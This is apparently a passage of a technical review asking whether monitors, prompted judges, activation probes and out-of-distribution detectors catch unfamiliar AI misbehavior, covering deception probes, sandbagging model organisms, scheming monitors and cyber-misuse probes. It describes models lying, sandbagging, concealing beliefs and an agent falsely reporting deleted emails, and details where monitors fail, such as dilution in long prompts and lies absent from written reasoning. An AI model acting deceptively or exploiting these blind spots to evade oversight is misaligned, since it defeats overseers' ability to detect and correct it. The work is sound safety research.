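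AutoMonitor-Bench gives a little evidence that a monitor fine-tuned on one kind of misbehavior can recognize another. One monitor was trained only on sycophancy in reasoning problems. On gaming in code, it had fewer misses than the untrained model (41% against 49%) and fewer false alarms (27% against 35%), so a change in threshold alone can't explain the improvement. But Yang and colleagues built both categories by adding a misleading cue to a task, so a monitor can detect either by noticing that the response followed the cue.

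This explanation risks being circular because nobody in these studies measured how similar two kinds of misbehavior were before looking at the results. Once detection has transferred between two kinds, it's easy to find a similarity between them. A developer with a monitor trained on cyber harm therefore has no reliable way to predict whether it will detect a new kind of misbehavior.

### A weak starting model

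The gains from training partly reflect how badly the model performed beforehand. The untrained Gemma model had AUROCs between 0.46 and 0.80, depending on the type of lie and the wording of the prompt. Hopkins and colleagues chose it because it left room for improvement, whereas Qwen3-235B left almost none.

But poor performance before fine-tuning can't explain why transfer was good in one study and poor in another, since the models in all three studies started out performing badly. It is more useful for judging when to fine-tune. Training can teach a small model to answer a question it handles poorly, but a model that already scores 0.98 has little to gain and might lose some flexibility.

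### Loss of general judgment

Fine-tuning a model on a single question can make it ignore the question. Martin and Roger observed two forms of this, which they call "overflowing" and "sticking". In overflowing, a monitor trained to flag cyberattacks also started to flag chemical harm and misinformation, even though they asked it only about cyberattacks. In sticking, they showed the monitor harmful conversations of the same sort as in training but asked whether the user was French. It kept answering yes, a mistake it didn't make before training.

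Overflowing would sometimes be useful for catching new kinds of misbehavior, since the monitor would flag harms that nobody listed. Sticking is a bigger problem because a developer who discovers a new kind will want to describe it in the prompt, and the monitor might ignore the description.

Both problems mostly went away when Martin and Roger followed the classification training with ordinary instruction-following examples, though performance on the original task dropped slightly. The damage seems narrow, since training on cyber harm did not measurably lower the model's scores on a general knowledge test or a test of following instructions.

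Hopkins and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning may have damaged their model's general ability to spot lies. Such damage probably explains some individual failures but not the overall pattern. If it were the main problem, the fine-tuned detector should have done worse on new types of lie than the model without fine-tuning, but on average it did slightly better. The AutoMonitor-Bench monitors also seem to have kept or improved their ability to separate gaming from honest work, once we allow for their lower rate of false alarms.

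Neither of these studies followed its classification training with instruction-following examples. Repeating them with that step added would show how much of the gap it closes.

### Describing the new kind in the prompt

The studies also differ in their test prompts, which may matter as much as closeness. Martin and Roger's monitor had never trained on agent transcripts, but its prompt listed side tasks, sabotage and attempts to escape oversight as things to look for. It also included a suggestion to compare the user's request with what the agent did and what it reported. The AutoMonitor-Bench prompt is just a request to audit a student's reasoning and response for misbehavior, and it does not mention loopholes.

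The monitor's instructions therefore covered the agent misbehavior, but its labeled examples did not. This is realistic for a developer who has heard about a problem but has no examples of it yet. Catching misbehavior nobody has thought of is harder, because a prompt can describe it only in general terms.

The lie study partly counts against this explanation. Several of its prompts included detailed definitions of lying, and the fine-tuned detectors still transferred poorly. A description may help only if the model has learned something relevant to it in training, or it may have to be more specific than a general definition of a lie. Martin and Roger could have separated the two effects by giving their cyber monitor a vague prompt for the agent transcripts. That experiment would be easy to run, and the result would reveal a lot about how these monitors will handle misbehavior that nobody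 anticipated.

### Prompted judges against trained monitors

A prompted judge is not fine-tuned on labeled examples that it could overfit to, so its performance should drop less on new kinds of misbehavior. *StepShield* (2026) tested a judge whose prompt contained a few example transcripts. Removing every example of a category from the prompt lowered the judge's score for timely detection by only 0.02 on average.

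The most useful comparison with trained monitors comes from *Training deliberative monitors for black box scheming*. Here "scheming" means pursuing an unauthorized goal and hiding this from the people overseeing the agent. The study trained monitors on up to 8,688 transcripts of agents' actions, without the agents' private reasoning. Each training example included a written analysis that gave the best innocent and best incriminating explanations of the agent's behavior, then a verdict. The study then tested the monitors on six datasets from sources not used in training, counting only performance at false positive rates up to 20%.

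The best trained monitor, built on the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, beat Gemini 2.5 Pro and small prompted models such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Nano, and it cost less to run. Larger prompted models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, did better but were much more expensive. So on unfamiliar data, training a small monitor works better than prompting a small model, but it doesn't beat prompting a strong one.

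This test is somewhat easier than the lie study's because most of the misbehavior in the test sets is some form of sabotage or unauthorized action, which the training set also contained. The settings, such as office work and machine-learning research, are new.

Within each model family, larger monitors transferred better than smaller ones, as we would expect if knowledge from pretraining helps a monitor recognize misbehavior it has no labels for. Broader training data also helped, though not at every step, and the largest gains came from adding the datasets that differed most from the original one. But each addition also made the training set larger, and the study found separately that more data improves transfer, so the gains may not come from variety alone. Park and Owens avoided this problem in their image study by keeping the number of training images fixed.

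### Where prompted judges still fail

Yang and colleagues also ran 22 models as prompted judges. These are older models, and current ones are probably better, but their mistakes are informative. The figures are again the miss rate, then the false positive rate:

| Judge | Safety violations | Sycophancy | Specification gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.49 / 0.29 | 0.29 / 0.25 | 0.18 / 0.50 |
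| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.01 / 0.47 | 0.33 / 0.21 | 0.10 / 0.65 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.06 / 0.40 | 0.24 / 0.18 | 0.21 / 0.55 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.14 / 0.52 | 0.49 / 0.14 | 0.38 / 0.47 |

Three of the four judges missed sycophancy more often than any other kind of misbehavior. A sycophantic answer to a math problem contains nothing that looks like misbehavior. The judge has to work out that the answer is wrong and that the user's hint led to it, so its math ability limits what it can catch.

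The judges caught most specification gaming, but they also flagged between 47% and 65% of honest responses to the same tasks. The judges may have reacted to the loophole, which is visible in the request whether or not the model used it.

Changing the prompt mostly reduced one type of error but increased the other. Requiring Gemini 2.5 Flash to quote evidence cut its overall miss rate from 15% to 7% but raised false alarms from 36% to 58%. Giving GPT-4o-mini a few labeled examples cut its miss rate from 36% to 18% but raised false alarms from 32% to 48%.

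The question a judge is asked can make a much larger difference. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, found that on one type of agent misuse, judges had an AUROC of 0.99 when asked about the agent's actions and 0.52 when asked about the content of the conversation. A prompted judge can therefore also miss misbehavior that the person writing the prompt didn't think to ask about.

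If the budget allows, a strong judge model prompted to check actions as well as words is the better choice for catching misbehavior that nobody has labeled. A fine-tuned monitor makes more sense for high volumes of traffic and for kinds of misbehavior with plenty of examples, preferably with some instruction-following training after fine-tuning.

Developers often combine a cheap monitor with a judge to save money, as Google did by sending only its probe's uncertain cases to a judge. This works well for familiar misbehavior. But the trained monitors in AutoMonitor-Bench labeled most of the gaming harmless rather than giving uncertain answers. If a cheap monitor gives a new kind of misbehavior a confidently low score, the judge never receives it. Sending the judge a random sample of the conversations the cheap monitor cleared would at least give it a chance to find some of the missed misbehavior.

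## Do probes on a model's activations transfer to new kinds of deception and misuse?

A probe reads a model's activations without changing the model, so it avoids the damage that fine-tuning can do to what the model has already learned. It may also detect information that never appears in the written output. If a language model represents lying, or helping an attacker, consistently, a probe should detect it in unfamiliar forms.

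Most tests so far concern deception, and probes have usually done much worse on new kinds of lies than on the kinds they were trained on. Some gave honest answers higher deception scores than lies. But probes trained on the new kind usually detected it well, so the activations contained useful information that the original probes hadn't learned to use.

### How to build a linear probe

The developer runs labeled conversations through the model, records the activations at one layer, usually somewhere in the middle, and averages them over the tokens of each reply. This leaves a single list of several thousand numbers per reply, x̄, and rescaling gives every entry an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across the training set. Logistic regression then finds the weights w and the constant b that minimize

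−Σ [ y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p) ] + λ‖w‖², with p = σ(w·x̄ + b)

Here y is 1 for a deceptive reply and 0 for an honest one, and p is the probe's score. The first term is large when the probe is confidently wrong. The second keeps the weights small, which matters because a probe often has more weights than training examples and could otherwise memorize them. The finished weights define a direction, and the probe scores a new reply by how far its average activation lies in that direction. (A simpler method skips the regression and uses the difference between the average deceptive reply and the average honest one as w.)

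The direction a probe learns depends on its training examples. Early lie probes were trained on true and false statements, and *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) recounts that some of them misclassified the negations of statements in their own training set. Those probes had evidently learned something narrower than truth.

In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tried to train a probe to detect the model's intention instead. They presented simple factual statements as the model's own replies, each one once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one. They left out the last five tokens of each statement, so the probe might receive "The blue whale is the" but not whether the next word was "largest" or "smallest". Because the remaining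 words were identical in both cases, the probe couldn't separate them by wording or by whether the statement was true. The researchers hoped this would force it to rely on the intent to deceive.

This argument has a gap because the instructions still differ. The activations may reflect the instruction to play a deceptive character, and a probe could learn to detect that role, which is absent when a model lies on its own initiative.

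### A promising first result

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested the probe, trained on a few simple facts, on Llama 3.3 70B in very different situations. In one, a model concealed that it had traded on inside information, and in another, it sandbagged on safety evaluations. The probe still achieved AUROCs above 0.96 in such tests.

The recall figures have held up less well. The original work reported at least 96% recall at a 1% false positive rate. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, could reproduce this only by copying an apparent discrepancy between the described method and the released code. The code set the threshold from individual token scores, although the probe judges a reply by its average token score. With the threshold set on averages, recall on the role-playing test fell from 96% to 73.2%. The correction doesn't affect the AUROCs, which don't depend on a threshold.

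### Ten datasets of deception

Natarajan and colleagues applied the same method to Gemma 2 9B, a much smaller model, and tested it on ten datasets of honest and deceptive replies. The standard probe's AUROC averaged 0.689 and ranged from 0.374 to 0.984. The probe did best when the model had explicit instructions to convince someone of a falsehood, which closely resembles the probe's training.

They then trained dozens of other probes using different pairs of instructions. Some pairs targeted a particular type of deception, such as bluffing, concealment or telling partial truths. The best single probe, chosen using 50 examples from each of three datasets, averaged 0.721. Picking the best specialized probe for each dataset after seeing the results raised the average to 0.797. Probes trained on examples from the target dataset scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets.

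The 0.797 is partly, but not entirely, due to the luck of picking the highest of many scores. Natarajan and colleagues found that the best of 16 probes on one half of a dataset was also the best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance. In a separate test on synthetic lies, the probe designed for a given type of lie was among the top three for that type in 8 of 16 cases, compared with 3 expected by chance. So matching the probe to the type of deception helps somewhat.

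This is little use against an unseen kind of deception, however, because a developer needs either labeled examples or a correct guess about its type to choose the matching probe. Even with perfect hindsight, the specialized probes closed only a bit more than a third of the gap to probes trained on the target, assuming the tenth dataset was not far behind the rest.

A probe trained and tested on the same dataset can get a near-perfect score by using any cue that separates the honest replies from the deceptive ones, such as a difference in the instructions that produced them. The score of 0.993 therefore shows that the activations differ between the two groups of replies, but not that the model represents deception in a way a probe could use on other datasets.

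Natarajan and colleagues think their probes detect intent. Across 2,000 probes, the choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, while the choice of facts explained 2.5%. But the instructions are the only difference between the two classes in training, so they would determine the direction each probe learns whether that direction encoded intent, a role or something else. The standard probe also flagged many harmless pieces of fiction, which suggests it partly detects role-play.

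Its worst result came from a dataset in which the model is under pressure to lie about facts it knows. In one case, the model speaks for Boeing and has instructions to protect its reputation. A customer asks whether Boeing knew about software problems before the 737 MAX crashes, and the model truthfully says yes. The standard probe flagged this answer as deceptive, but a probe trained on instructions to tell overt lies did not. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the standard probe may treat telling the truth as deceptive when the role calls for a lie.

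The standard probe scored 0.518 on Gemma's sandbagging, far below its result on Llama 3.3 70B. Model size may explain some of the difference, since Cooney and colleagues later found that the same type of probe works better on more capable models.

### Useful information, wrong direction

A probe could fail on a new kind of deception because the activations don't distinguish it from honesty, or because the probe learned a direction that works only on the old kind. Yoo and Skapars (2026) tried to tell these two causes apart in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*.

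They trained a probe on Llama 3.1 8B's honest and deceptive replies in role-playing scenarios. Its AUROC on sandbagging was 0.606, compared with 0.869 for a probe trained on sandbagging directly. They then restricted the role-playing probe to a small part of the activations, called a subspace, as follows:

1. Find the 100 directions in which the role-playing activations vary most, known as principal components.
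2. Train a probe on the role-playing data using one component at a time, and keep the component that gives the highest AUROC on labeled sandbagging examples.
3. Add whichever component raises that AUROC most, retraining on the role-playing data each time, and stop when none adds more than 0.001.

The search uses sandbagging labels to choose which components the probe may use, but the probe's weights are still trained only on role-playing. With about 14 components, the probe had an AUROC of 0.832 on sandbagging examples kept out of the search, nearly as good as direct training. On reports that might conceal insider trading, the same procedure raised the AUROC from 0.706 to 0.929.

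So the role-playing data contained directions that work on sandbagging, but ordinary training mixed them with others that don't. The two-feature monitor has the same problem. It learned the boundary m + 3s = 5, but training on the same examples without the cue s gives the boundary m = 0.5, and the monitor then catches the unseen kind.

The useful components are hard to find without labels from the new kind of deception. Keeping the components with the largest weights in the original probe didn't help, and keeping those that varied most did much worse than the search on both sandbagging and the insider-trading reports.

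A probe built from the components that best separated sandbagging from honest replies still did worse than chance, because its weights were learned from role-playing. A component may score high for lies in one dataset and low for lies in the other. To transfer, it has to separate lies from honest replies in both datasets, with lies scoring higher in both or lower in both.

Yoo and Skapars also tried a method that needs no examples of the new kind. They showed a language model the training examples with the highest and lowest values on each component, then asked it to describe the contrast and rate how well it would carry over to other situations. A probe using the 19 top-rated components scored 0.881 on the insider-trading reports, closing 78% of the gap between the original probe and the one found by the search. On sandbagging it scored only 0.662, closing 25% of the gap. The method is promising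 but barely tested, since these experiments used one model and one training set.

A probe may learn to detect the subject area of a prompt instead of the misbehavior. Fomin, David and LeVi, in *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action*, found that activations in the same Llama model revealed a prompt's subject area almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.999. Their best probe for predicting whether the model would misbehave had an AUROC of 0.801, and its accuracy was only 5.1 points higher than always guessing the more common outcome. When they trained on one subject area and tested on another, there was no gain in five of six combinations.

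Predicting misbehavior is harder than detecting it because it hasn't happened yet. But these results fit the idea that a probe can easily learn to recognize the setting of its bad examples, which is useless in a different setting.

### Probes that point backward

An AUROC well below 0.5, such as the 0.374 above, means that the probe tends to score honest statements as more deceptive than lies. Reversing its scores wouldn't fix this, because the developer would need labeled examples to know when to reverse them, and the reversed probe would fail on the lies it used to catch.

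Several types of detector did little better than chance in many settings of Liars' Bench, a collection of lies generated by open models (Kretschmar et al., 2025). The lies vary in both the reason for lying and what the lie is about. To decide what counts as a lie, Kretschmar and colleagues first check what the model believes, much as Hopkins and colleagues did.

*Beyond Liars' Bench* used four of its tests. In "convincing game", the model has to persuade a user of something false about itself, such as that it is human. In "gender secret", the model has learned the user's gender but denies knowing it. The other two tests involve dangerous subjects. In one, the model picks a multiple-choice answer it believes is wrong, to avoid helping with a weapon. In the other, it says it doesn't know how to do something hazardous when it does.

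The study trained probes on direct lies from another dataset. These are the AUROCs of a standard logistic-regression probe on Mistral Small 24B. The last column comes from a probe trained on half of each test set.

| Test | Early layer | Deeper layer | Target-trained probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing game | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Gender secret | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Wrong answer on a dangerous subject | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.75–0.82 |
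| Denial of dangerous knowledge | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.94–0.95 |

(The comparison slightly favors the target-trained probe. It reads the activations after a follow-up question about whether the reply was deceptive, while the logistic probe reads the reply itself.)

More flexible probes did hardly any better on the denials, scoring between 0.12 and 0.16. The original Liars' Bench work also found a low score, reporting 0.12 for one probe on Llama 3.3 70B. The problem was milder on Gemma 2 27B, where the logistic probe scored 0.35.

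*Beyond Liars' Bench* suggests that a model represents ordinary fabrications and safety-driven denials in opposite ways. A simpler possibility is that the probe partly detects bad conduct in general. In this test, the model lies by cautiously saying "I don't know" and answers honestly by admitting that it knows something dangerous. A probe that responded to how harmful an answer seems would score the honest answer as more deceptive than the lie. The study tested neither explanation.

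Random labeling errors can't explain an AUROC of 0.12, because they push the score toward 0.5. Labeling errors may matter for the multiple-choice test, though. When Cooney and colleagues had a model recheck the Llama 3.3 70B examples, it disagreed with the answer marked correct in 34% of the cases labeled as lies.

Training on more types of lie did not solve the problem. The study compared training on fabrication, exaggeration and omission separately with training on all three together, and the mixture did not perform best on any test. But three types may be too few for variety to help.

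EleutherAI had similar trouble in a July 2026 lie-detection contest. Its linear probes often did well on the practice data but fell to chance or reversed on the test sets. When the team later checked five of its probes on a wide range of deception datasets, each probe reversed on at least one dataset by a statistically significant margin.

On the same test set, the contest's baseline probe had an AUROC of 0.95 for a Qwen model but 0.475 for a Nemotron model. EleutherAI ended up using only one linear probe, and only for transcripts that involved tools and contained no factual claims a judge could check.

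Most of the team's success came from a small judge model that read the transcripts. It averaged 0.926 across the models and test sets, and adding information from inside the models raised the average only to 0.945.

EleutherAI points out that the comparison may have favored text-based judges because so many of the lies concerned general knowledge. The team tested this by giving judges 120 trivia questions, each followed by the same reply, in which a model said it didn't know the answer. The model did know the answer to half of them. The identical replies contained no clues, yet the judges' AUROCs were between 0.66 and 0.76. Whether the small judge could answer a question itself predicted the right label even better, with an AUROC of about 0.82. Judges seem to have guessed what the other model knew from what they knew themselves. That wouldn't work if an agent lied about something only it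 had seen.

### Lies that training puts into a model

In most of these tests, a prompt leads the model to lie. A more worrying case is a model that learned to lie in training and does so even when nothing in the conversation prompts it to. Researchers imitate this case with model organisms, models they deliberately train to show a chosen misbehavior.

It is hard to know whether such a model is really lying. A model trained to say that the sky is green lies only if it still believes otherwise. It might have come to believe the claim, or it might produce the sentence as a reflex. Cooney and colleagues, of the UK AI Security Institute, reviewed seven families of earlier model organisms and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. If they didn't hold those beliefs, some of the probes that seemed to miss their lies may have been correct not to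 flag them.

Cooney and colleagues therefore built 13 new organisms from two Qwen models that write out their reasoning before they answer. One type treats the user as female. When asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it writes in its reasoning that the user is a woman and uses the feminine form of the verb. If the user then asks whether it knows their gender, it writes in its reasoning that it does but should deny it, and denies it in its answer. Other types invent academic citations or deliberately make mistakes on math questions in English.

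To create an organism, they gave a model detailed instructions for the hidden behavior and collected its responses to about 2,000 questions. They then made small edits to the responses and trained the model on them without the instructions, so that it would behave that way without being told.

They checked for the hidden beliefs in two ways. When collecting lies to test the detectors on, they discarded any response whose reasoning showed no clear sign of the belief. They also gave some of the organisms new tasks in which the belief was relevant but nobody asked about it. The organisms with a secret about gender used it in 60% of these tasks when built on the older Qwen model and in 78% when built on the newer one. The organisms that sandbag on math reasoned about sandbagging on 94% of new math problems.

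The detectors included Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe and a new "Did-You-Lie" probe, which reads the model's activations at its yes-or-no answer to whether it lied in its last message. A third detector uses how strongly the model leans toward yes or no on 50 unrelated questions posed after the reply. All three had to be retrained for every model, including each model organism.

Cooney and colleagues first tested the detectors on prompted lies about trivia, using 31 models with between 2 billion and 1 trillion parameters. Every detector tended to do better on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71 (1 would mean that a detector always did better on the more capable model). This gives some reason to hope that lies become easier to detect from models' activations as models improve.

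But all three did much worse on trained-in lies than on prompted lies by the same underlying models. The table shows median balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained-in lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained-in lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
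| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

Part of the fall comes from the thresholds, which Cooney and colleagues set so that about 1% of ordinary replies would raise an alarm. If the false positive rate was also 1% in these tests, the Goldowsky-Dill probe went from catching about 71% of lies to about 5%. But its AUROC of 0.75 means it still scored a random lie above a random honest answer 75% of the time, so some of the signal survived, as with the image detector FOX. The developer would need examples of the new lies to choose a threshold that uses that signal.

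The prompted and trained-in lies also differ in subject, since the prompted ones were about trivia and the trained-in ones were denials about the user's gender. To separate the effect of subject from the effect of training, Cooney and colleagues instructed an ordinary Qwen model to keep the gender secret. The Goldowsky-Dill probe again did no better than chance, at 0.50, so it fails on this type of lie whether the lie is prompted or trained in. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85, so its poor performance on the trained model seems to come from the training, although this comparison covers only one type of secret on one model.

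A fourth detector, a judge that reads the model's reasoning as well as its answer, kept a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained-in lies. The test design favored this judge because Cooney and colleagues included only lies where the written reasoning revealed the hidden belief. The excluded lies, where the model didn't mention its belief, would have been much harder for the judge to detect.

On the prompted lies, this judge depended heavily on written reasoning. It scored above 0.90 for most recent models, but between 0.52 and 0.60 for four older ones that don't write out their reasoning, including Llama 3.3 70B. The Goldowsky-Dill probe scored between 0.74 and 0.84 on the same four. So the probe is the better choice when there is no written reasoning, and Lindsey expects models to do more of their thinking without writing it out.

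Probes have also had mixed results on models trained to sandbag, or hide their abilities. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team trained such models and another tried to identify them. Deception probes gave clearly raised scores to a sandbagging model called Cedar across many evaluations. For another model, Oak, the scores were no higher while it was sandbagging than after it received the password that restored its abilities. Cooney and colleagues note that the study's researchers doubted their models thought of themselves as sandbagging. If that doubt is right, Oak may have had no deceptive intent for a probe to detect.

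### Eighteen signs of misalignment

The best result for probes on unfamiliar data comes from a method that looks for many small signs instead of one general concept. *Probing the Misaligned Thinking Process of Language Models* trains linear probes to recognize 18 "indicators", which are elements of the thinking behind misaligned behavior. An automated process wrote the multi-turn training conversations.

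The study then tested the probes on established benchmarks, on misbehavior that other models had drawn out automatically, and on natural harmless conversations. Across five misaligned behaviors, the probes had an AUROC of 0.935 on out-of-distribution benchmarks, compared with an average of 0.689 for the standard deception probe. This matched a strong language-model judge. The probes also raised few false alarms on harmless conversations.

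An unfamiliar type of deception may still involve some familiar steps, so probes that detect enough of those steps might catch a behavior that wasn't in the training data. But the study's abstract doesn't describe withholding any of the five behaviors, and the indicators were meant to span a range of misaligned behaviors. The 0.935 result is good evidence that the probes work on new sources and in new settings. To test them on new kinds of behavior, researchers would have to choose the indicators and write the training conversations without one of the behaviors in mind, then test the probes on it.

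In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) adapted the approach to agents that use tools. They trained separate probes for false claims, concealment and evasive wording, using real and synthetic transcripts. In one of their test cases, an agent ran out of allowed queries and deleted no emails, then told the user it had deleted all the ones requested.

The probe for false claims had an AUROC of 0.979 on real transcripts from Gemini agents. But with a threshold that flagged 1% of harmless turns, it caught only 7 of the 37 transcripts with false claims (18.9%). At 2% it caught 56.8%, and at 5% it caught all of them.

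Even these thresholds allow more false alarms than the percentages suggest, because they apply to single turns, and transcripts in the benchmark averaged 16 turns. If false alarms were independent across turns, a 1% rate per turn would flag about 15% of harmless 16-turn transcripts, and a 5% rate would flag more than half. The probe's training data included false claims, so these results also reflect its performance on a kind of deception it was trained on.

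Zhang and colleagues fed each finished transcript to another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and probed that model's activations rather than those of the agents themselves. This makes it possible to monitor an agent whose activations aren't available, but the probe can find only what a reader would understand from the transcript, so it can't detect an intention that the agent kept out of it.

### Google's probes for cyberattack requests

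Google has deployed probes on Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár and colleagues tested many designs before this deployment and found that a probe can fail badly when only the setting changes. They trained almost all of the probes on short prompts and multi-turn conversations, but also tested them on very long prompts, which placed a harmful request before, after or among large amounts of code. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

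| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Ordinary long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 0.0% |
| MultiMax probe | 15.3% | 0.4% | 30.5% | 7.8% |
| Rolling attention probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe, trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 1.2% |
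| Prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 0.7% |

The averaged linear probe missed nearly all the long attacks because the many ordinary tokens in a long prompt outweigh the few harmful ones in the average. Suppose each token of a harmful request scores 8 and each ordinary token scores −2. A prompt with 100 tokens of each averages 3, so the probe flags it. If the same request appears among 900,000 ordinary tokens, the average is about −1.999, almost the same as the −2 for a prompt with no harmful request.

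An attention probe learns to give some tokens more weight than others, but in a long prompt, the many ordinary tokens can still outweigh a harmful request. MultiMax uses several sets of weights, takes the highest-scoring token for each, and adds up those scores, so the length of the prompt can't dilute the request. But among hundreds of thousands of tokens, a few harmless ones are likely to score high by accident, which would explain why MultiMax raised so many false alarms.

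The rolling attention probe takes a weighted average over every stretch of ten tokens and uses the highest average, so a single odd token matters less. Kramár and colleagues chose this design for their further experiments. The probe did better than the prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash on long attacks but much worse on multi-turn attacks, even though its training set included such attacks.

Adding long prompts to the training data also helped. It reduced the attention probe's miss rate on long attacks from 87.9% to 1.3%, but made training 22 times as expensive. Kramár and colleagues conclude that a probe needs both a suitable design and varied training data to perform well across many settings. Their training set also included harmless security questions, such as how a famous past breach happened, so that the probe would not flag every mention of hacking.

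These results are encouraging for a developer who wants to detect a known kind of misuse in more settings. They don't show that a probe can recognize a new kind, since every attack in the tests was a request for help with hacking. Kramár and colleagues also knew in advance that real prompts could be very long, so they could test the probe on long prompts, find the part that failed and redesign it. A developer can't build such a test for misbehavior that nobody has anticipated.

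## Can a detector of the unfamiliar catch what a classifier misses?

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector flags whatever differs from familiar, safe conversations. It needs no examples of misbehavior, so it might catch kinds nobody has anticipated. In tests by Feng and colleagues, adding two such detectors to a guard model raised average recall on unseen kinds from 31.3% to 39.2%. But the detectors barely helped with the kinds the guard model missed almost completely.

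### Two measures of unfamiliarity

Perplexity is calculated from the probability that a language model gives each token, based on the tokens before it. For a text of n tokens,

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) · Σ ln p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) )

If every token gets a probability of 1/2, the perplexity is 2. Lower probabilities give a higher perplexity.

Perplexity averages over all the tokens, so a few surprising ones make little difference. Suppose a conversation has 200 tokens, of which 195 get a probability of 0.5 and five get 0.01. Its perplexity is 2.2, compared with 2 without the five surprising tokens. If half the tokens had a probability of 0.1 and the rest 0.5, the perplexity would be 4.5.

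Two dimensions are enough to show how Mahalanobis distance allows for the shape of the cloud of safe conversations. Suppose we describe each conversation by only two numbers, the length of the request and the length of the reply, and rescale both to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Long requests usually get long replies, so let the correlation be 0.9. The general formula then reduces to

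D² = (x₁² − 1.8·x₁x₂ + x₂²) / 0.19

A very long request with a very long reply, at (2, 2), has a distance of 2.1. A fairly long request with a fairly short reply, at (1, −1), has a distance of 4.5, although it is only half as far from the center in a straight line. The second conversation is more suspicious because longer requests usually get longer replies.

But an average-length lie in reply to an average-length request is at (0, 0), so its distance is zero. Real detectors use thousands of activations instead of two lengths, but they can also miss a lie if those activations don't distinguish it from an honest reply.

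### Unfamiliar data that looks normal

Even a good model of familiar data can give unfamiliar data a higher probability. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) showed this in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*. They trained an image model called Glow on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, then tested it on new CIFAR-10 photographs and on photographs of house numbers. The new CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.46 bits per dimension and the house numbers averaged 2.39, where a lower number means the model gives the image a higher likelihood.

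The same thing happened with two other types of generative model, and averaging five copies of Glow didn't help. But a model trained on house numbers did not rate the CIFAR-10 photographs as more likely than house numbers.

House numbers have roughly the same average pixel values as the photographs but vary less. A bell curve shows why this matters. If we fit one with average 0 and variance 1 to the familiar data, new data with average 0 and variance s² has an average log-density of

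−½ ln(2π) − s²/2

The likelihood is highest when s² is smallest, so data bunched near the center gets a higher likelihood than the data we fitted the curve to. Nalisnick and colleagues made images more likely under their model by turning them grayer.

A follow-up paper, *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019), suggests a partial remedy, which is to test whether an input's likelihood is typical of the familiar data. An input can have a high likelihood and still be unusual. In a bell curve with 100 dimensions, for example, the density is highest at the center, but almost every sample lies about 10 standard deviations away from it. The test caught the unfamiliar data in several of the difficult cases. The perplexity detector for conversations flags only high scores, so it would miss misbehavior in unusually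 predictable language.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that a model of familiar data can't show by itself where an input came from. It estimates how likely the input is among familiar cases, but we also need to know how likely it is among unfamiliar cases, and nobody has a model of those.

In one of their examples, familiar values follow a bell curve centered on 0 and unfamiliar values follow one centered on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar values treats 2 and −2 as equally suspicious, which gives an AUROC of 0.86. Moving the model's center far to the left makes it fit the familiar values much worse, but raises the AUROC to 0.92, the best possible, because only high values now look suspicious. Choosing to move it left requires knowing that the unfamiliar values are high.

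Measuring distance in a neural network's features has a different weakness, because those features may not separate new inputs from familiar ones. Li and colleagues trained an image classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks, then tried to detect dogs using Mahalanobis distance. The AUROC was 0.537, barely better than guessing. The classifier was never trained to tell cats from dogs, so its features for the two largely overlapped.

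Models learn more distinctions as they get larger, but the improvement is slow. On one difficult pair of datasets, a classifier trained on labeled examples of both the familiar and the unfamiliar images had an AUROC below 0.95, even with features from the largest model tested. Detectors without those labels did worse. Using only the most relevant features improved the Mahalanobis distance detector by more than 10 points on average, but the features that worked best for one unfamiliar dataset made detection worse on others. Yoo and Skapars had much the same problem when they searched for the parts of a model's activations that would help a probe detect a new kind of lie.

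### What theory rules out

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, extend their 2022 proof that no method can work in general. A method A receives a sample S of n familiar examples and produces a detector. The unfamiliar cases are absent from S but count toward the detector's error R on the full mixture D. Detection is learnable if

E[ R(A(S)) ] − (lowest R possible) ≤ ε(n)

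for every mixture D under consideration, where ε(n) shrinks to zero as n grows. In other words, with enough familiar data, the method must come close to the best available detector whatever the unfamiliar data turns out to be.

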